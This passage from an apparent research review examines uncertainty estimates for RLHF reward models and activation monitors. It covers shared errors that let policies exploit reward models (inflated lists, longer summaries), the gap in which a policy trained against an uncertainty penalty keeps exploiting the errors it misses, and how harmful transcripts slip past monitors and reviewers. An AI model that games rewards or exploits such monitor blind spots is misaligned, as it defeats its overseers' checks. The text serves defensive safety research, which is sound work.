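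This is direct evidence of uncertainty about features. Models fine-tuned with different seeds start from the same pretrained features, so they share errors that a different pretraining run would not have produced. A last-layer posterior covers even less variation than these fine-tuning runs, which could change every layer. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same criticism of methods with an analytic confidence region, such as AdvPO. These methods account for the limited number of comparisons but not for uncertainty about the pretrained representations.

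Varying the pretraining produced a moderate practical gain. On summaries, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging five models with different fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%, so fine-tuning differences provided less than half of the improvement. Subtracting the standard deviation or taking the minimum seldom did better than these simple averages, so the experiment supports using diverse reward models more than it supports penalising their disagreement.

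Even different pretraining did not prevent errors that all the models shared:

- When the policy learned to be helpful, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data had them.
- When it learned to summarise well, its summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text.
- When it learned to be factual, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

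Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so disagreement could not reveal them. A last-layer posterior would probably also fail to flag the lists. The reward models were trained on roughly 22,000 comparisons, which would include about 3,500 answers with lists, so an individual list would resemble the training data. The frequency of lists changed, and a score computed for one response at a time cannot detect that. AdvPO's penalty does depend on the policy's average features, but it is small in directions that the training data cover well.

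Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors when its members were fine-tuned from the same language model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still treats shared failures as an open problem, even for ensembles whose members had different pretraining.

### The choice of backbone

*RewardUQ* (2026) shows that the value of a last-layer score depends heavily on the backbone. It compares a Bayesian linear head with an ensemble of small networks on frozen features, an ensemble of LoRA adapters, and a dropout-based method. The backbones came from two families, the general Qwen3 language models and a version of Qwen3 that its developers had already trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons.

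The Bayesian linear head performed best in most settings, but it trailed the ensemble of small networks when trained on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. The two methods with frozen features did well on the specialised backbones, but on the general ones they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method, which can both change the features. A last-layer posterior may therefore be a good choice for a reward model whose features already suit the task, but a poor one for a new head on a general model.

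The measure used for this ranking depends on accuracy as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two rewards do not overlap. Confident correct predictions raise the score and confident errors lower it. A model that always output zero uncertainty would score 0.62 at 90% accuracy and 0.24 at 70%. Better features could therefore improve the score even if the uncertainty estimates were useless.

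Comparing separate intervals also ignores the correlation between the two rewards. In the example with 100 comparisons, suppose two new responses have features (1, 5) and (−1, 5). Under the posterior built from differences, with the unweighted curvature that *RewardUQ* uses, each reward has a variance of about 25, but the difference between the rewards has a variance of only 0.01. The intervals overlap, yet the posterior assigns almost all its probability to one response being better. The variance of the difference is more relevant for choosing between responses to one prompt.

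Other recent methods change what the penalty measures or how the model forms its rewards. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises the distance between a response's features and those of the starting policy's responses, scaled by their covariance. This penalty has the same mathematical form as a last-layer standard deviation, but it measures departure from the starting policy, so it can also penalise real improvements. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from a sparse set of non-negative factors, partly to suppress irrelevant cues such as length. It reports much less overoptimisation and greater robustness to changes in the data. Because the method changes the rewards as well as the uncertainty, it is unclear from these results how much the uncertainty contributed.

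### Sending doubtful cases to a reviewer

An *activation monitor* reads a model's activations and estimates the probability that a transcript is harmful. If the monitor is a linear classifier, it has the same structure as a reward head, so a last-layer Laplace approximation applies directly.

The monitor's uncertainty can help reviewers choose which transcripts to check. Suppose a monitor misses 40 harmful transcripts in a million, and reviewers can read the most uncertain 1%, which is 10,000 transcripts. If the uncertainty is unrelated to the misses, the reviewers will see 0.4 of the missed transcripts on average. If half the misses fall in that 1%, they will see 20 with the same monitor and the same amount of review.

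A high AUROC does not guarantee the second outcome. If the other 20 misses are spread evenly over the remaining 99% of transcripts, the AUROC for finding misses is about 0.745. A score that spread all 40 misses evenly over the most uncertain 51% would have the same AUROC, but its top 1% would contain only about 0.8 misses on average. The operator should therefore measure the share of misses that fall within the review budget.

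A last-layer posterior can improve this share by moving unfamiliar transcripts up the queue. For example, one transcript might have a logit of −2 and a variance of 0.5, and another a logit of −6 and a variance of 40. The ordinary monitor gives them probabilities of harm of 12% and 0.2%, so it ranks the first higher. The probit formula gives 14% and 19%, which reverses the order.

This helps only if unfamiliar transcripts are more likely to be misses. Suppose 3% of the traffic, or 30,000 transcripts, is in a rare format and gets the highest uncertainty scores, and 20 of the 40 misses are in that format. The reviewers have time to read only a third of these transcripts. If the score cannot separate the misses from the harmless transcripts in that format, the reviewers will see about seven of the 20 misses.

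Some evidence for this approach comes from reward modelling. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast reward model for most comparisons and sends the uncertain ones to a slower language model that reasons about its verdict. On reward-model benchmarks, this was significantly more accurate than sending the same number at random. It also improved policies during reinforcement learning. The result carries over to activation monitors only in part, because reward models make many errors on benchmark comparisons, whereas a monitor may have only a few misses in a million.

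The reviewer also has to recognise the harm. A second model trained on similar data may accept the same harmful transcripts as the monitor, and Gorbett and colleagues found that the errors of their linear probes were correlated even across model families. If the second model recognises only half of the 20 harmful transcripts it receives that the monitor missed, the system catches 10 of them.

### Tests before relying on a score

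A developer should first test how well the score ranks errors on data that differ from the training set in realistic ways, such as later dates, new languages or new kinds of task. For a monitor, the test should measure the share of misses that fall within the review budget. Misses are hard to collect, because reading transcripts at random would turn up only one in every 25,000. The developer will probably need to plant harmful transcripts or use cases that came to light in other ways, and these may be easier or harder to detect than the unknown misses. The sample also needs to be large, because if 20 of 40 known misses fall within the budget, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 35% to 65%.

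The score must also beat simpler alternatives with the same budget. For a two-class monitor, the main alternative is the probability of harm it predicts. Temperature scaling doesn't affect this comparison because it doesn't change the order of transcripts. For a reward model choosing which comparisons to send to a judge, the simplest alternative is the gap between the two rewards. Xu and colleagues beat random selection, which is an easier test.

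For a penalised reward, the equivalent of temperature scaling is changing β, because dividing every reward by T has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by T. The developer should therefore compare the penalised reward with an ordinary reward at its best β. Coste and colleagues did this for ensembles by trying many values of β, and the ensembles still performed better. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 0.05 in their tests with human preferences, so a better-tuned β might have reduced the advantage of their last-layer penalty.

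The final test of an uncertainty score has to come after optimisation against that score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a reward model has to be reliable in the regions that optimisation will move towards, as well as on existing labels. The same applies to its uncertainty estimates, because optimising a reward penalised for uncertainty selects for errors that the penalty misses.

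Suppose a reward model overrates 1% of a policy's responses so much that any one of them would win a best-of-n selection. The uncertainty score flags 90% of these, and the penalty stops them from winning. The other 10% look as certain as ordinary responses. On a random sample, the score would have an excellent AUROC of about 0.95. The table gives the probability that an overrated response wins.

| Responses drawn (n) | No penalty | With penalty |
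|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Flagging nine out of ten overrated responses lets the developer draw about ten times as many samples at the same risk. A test on ordinary responses would not show how quickly this protection runs out as the number of samples grows.

*RewardUQ* deliberately omits this test, to separate the quality of the uncertainty from the complications of reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues did optimise against their last-layer uncertainty, and report that it stayed stable under AdvPO but rose sharply under ordinary training. That alone is weak evidence, because a policy trained to avoid uncertainty should keep it low whether or not its responses are good. The gold reward also stayed high, which is stronger evidence.

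The judge in this test should not share the reward model's training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation when they graded their policies with a language model that had not seen the preference data than when they used their larger reward model.
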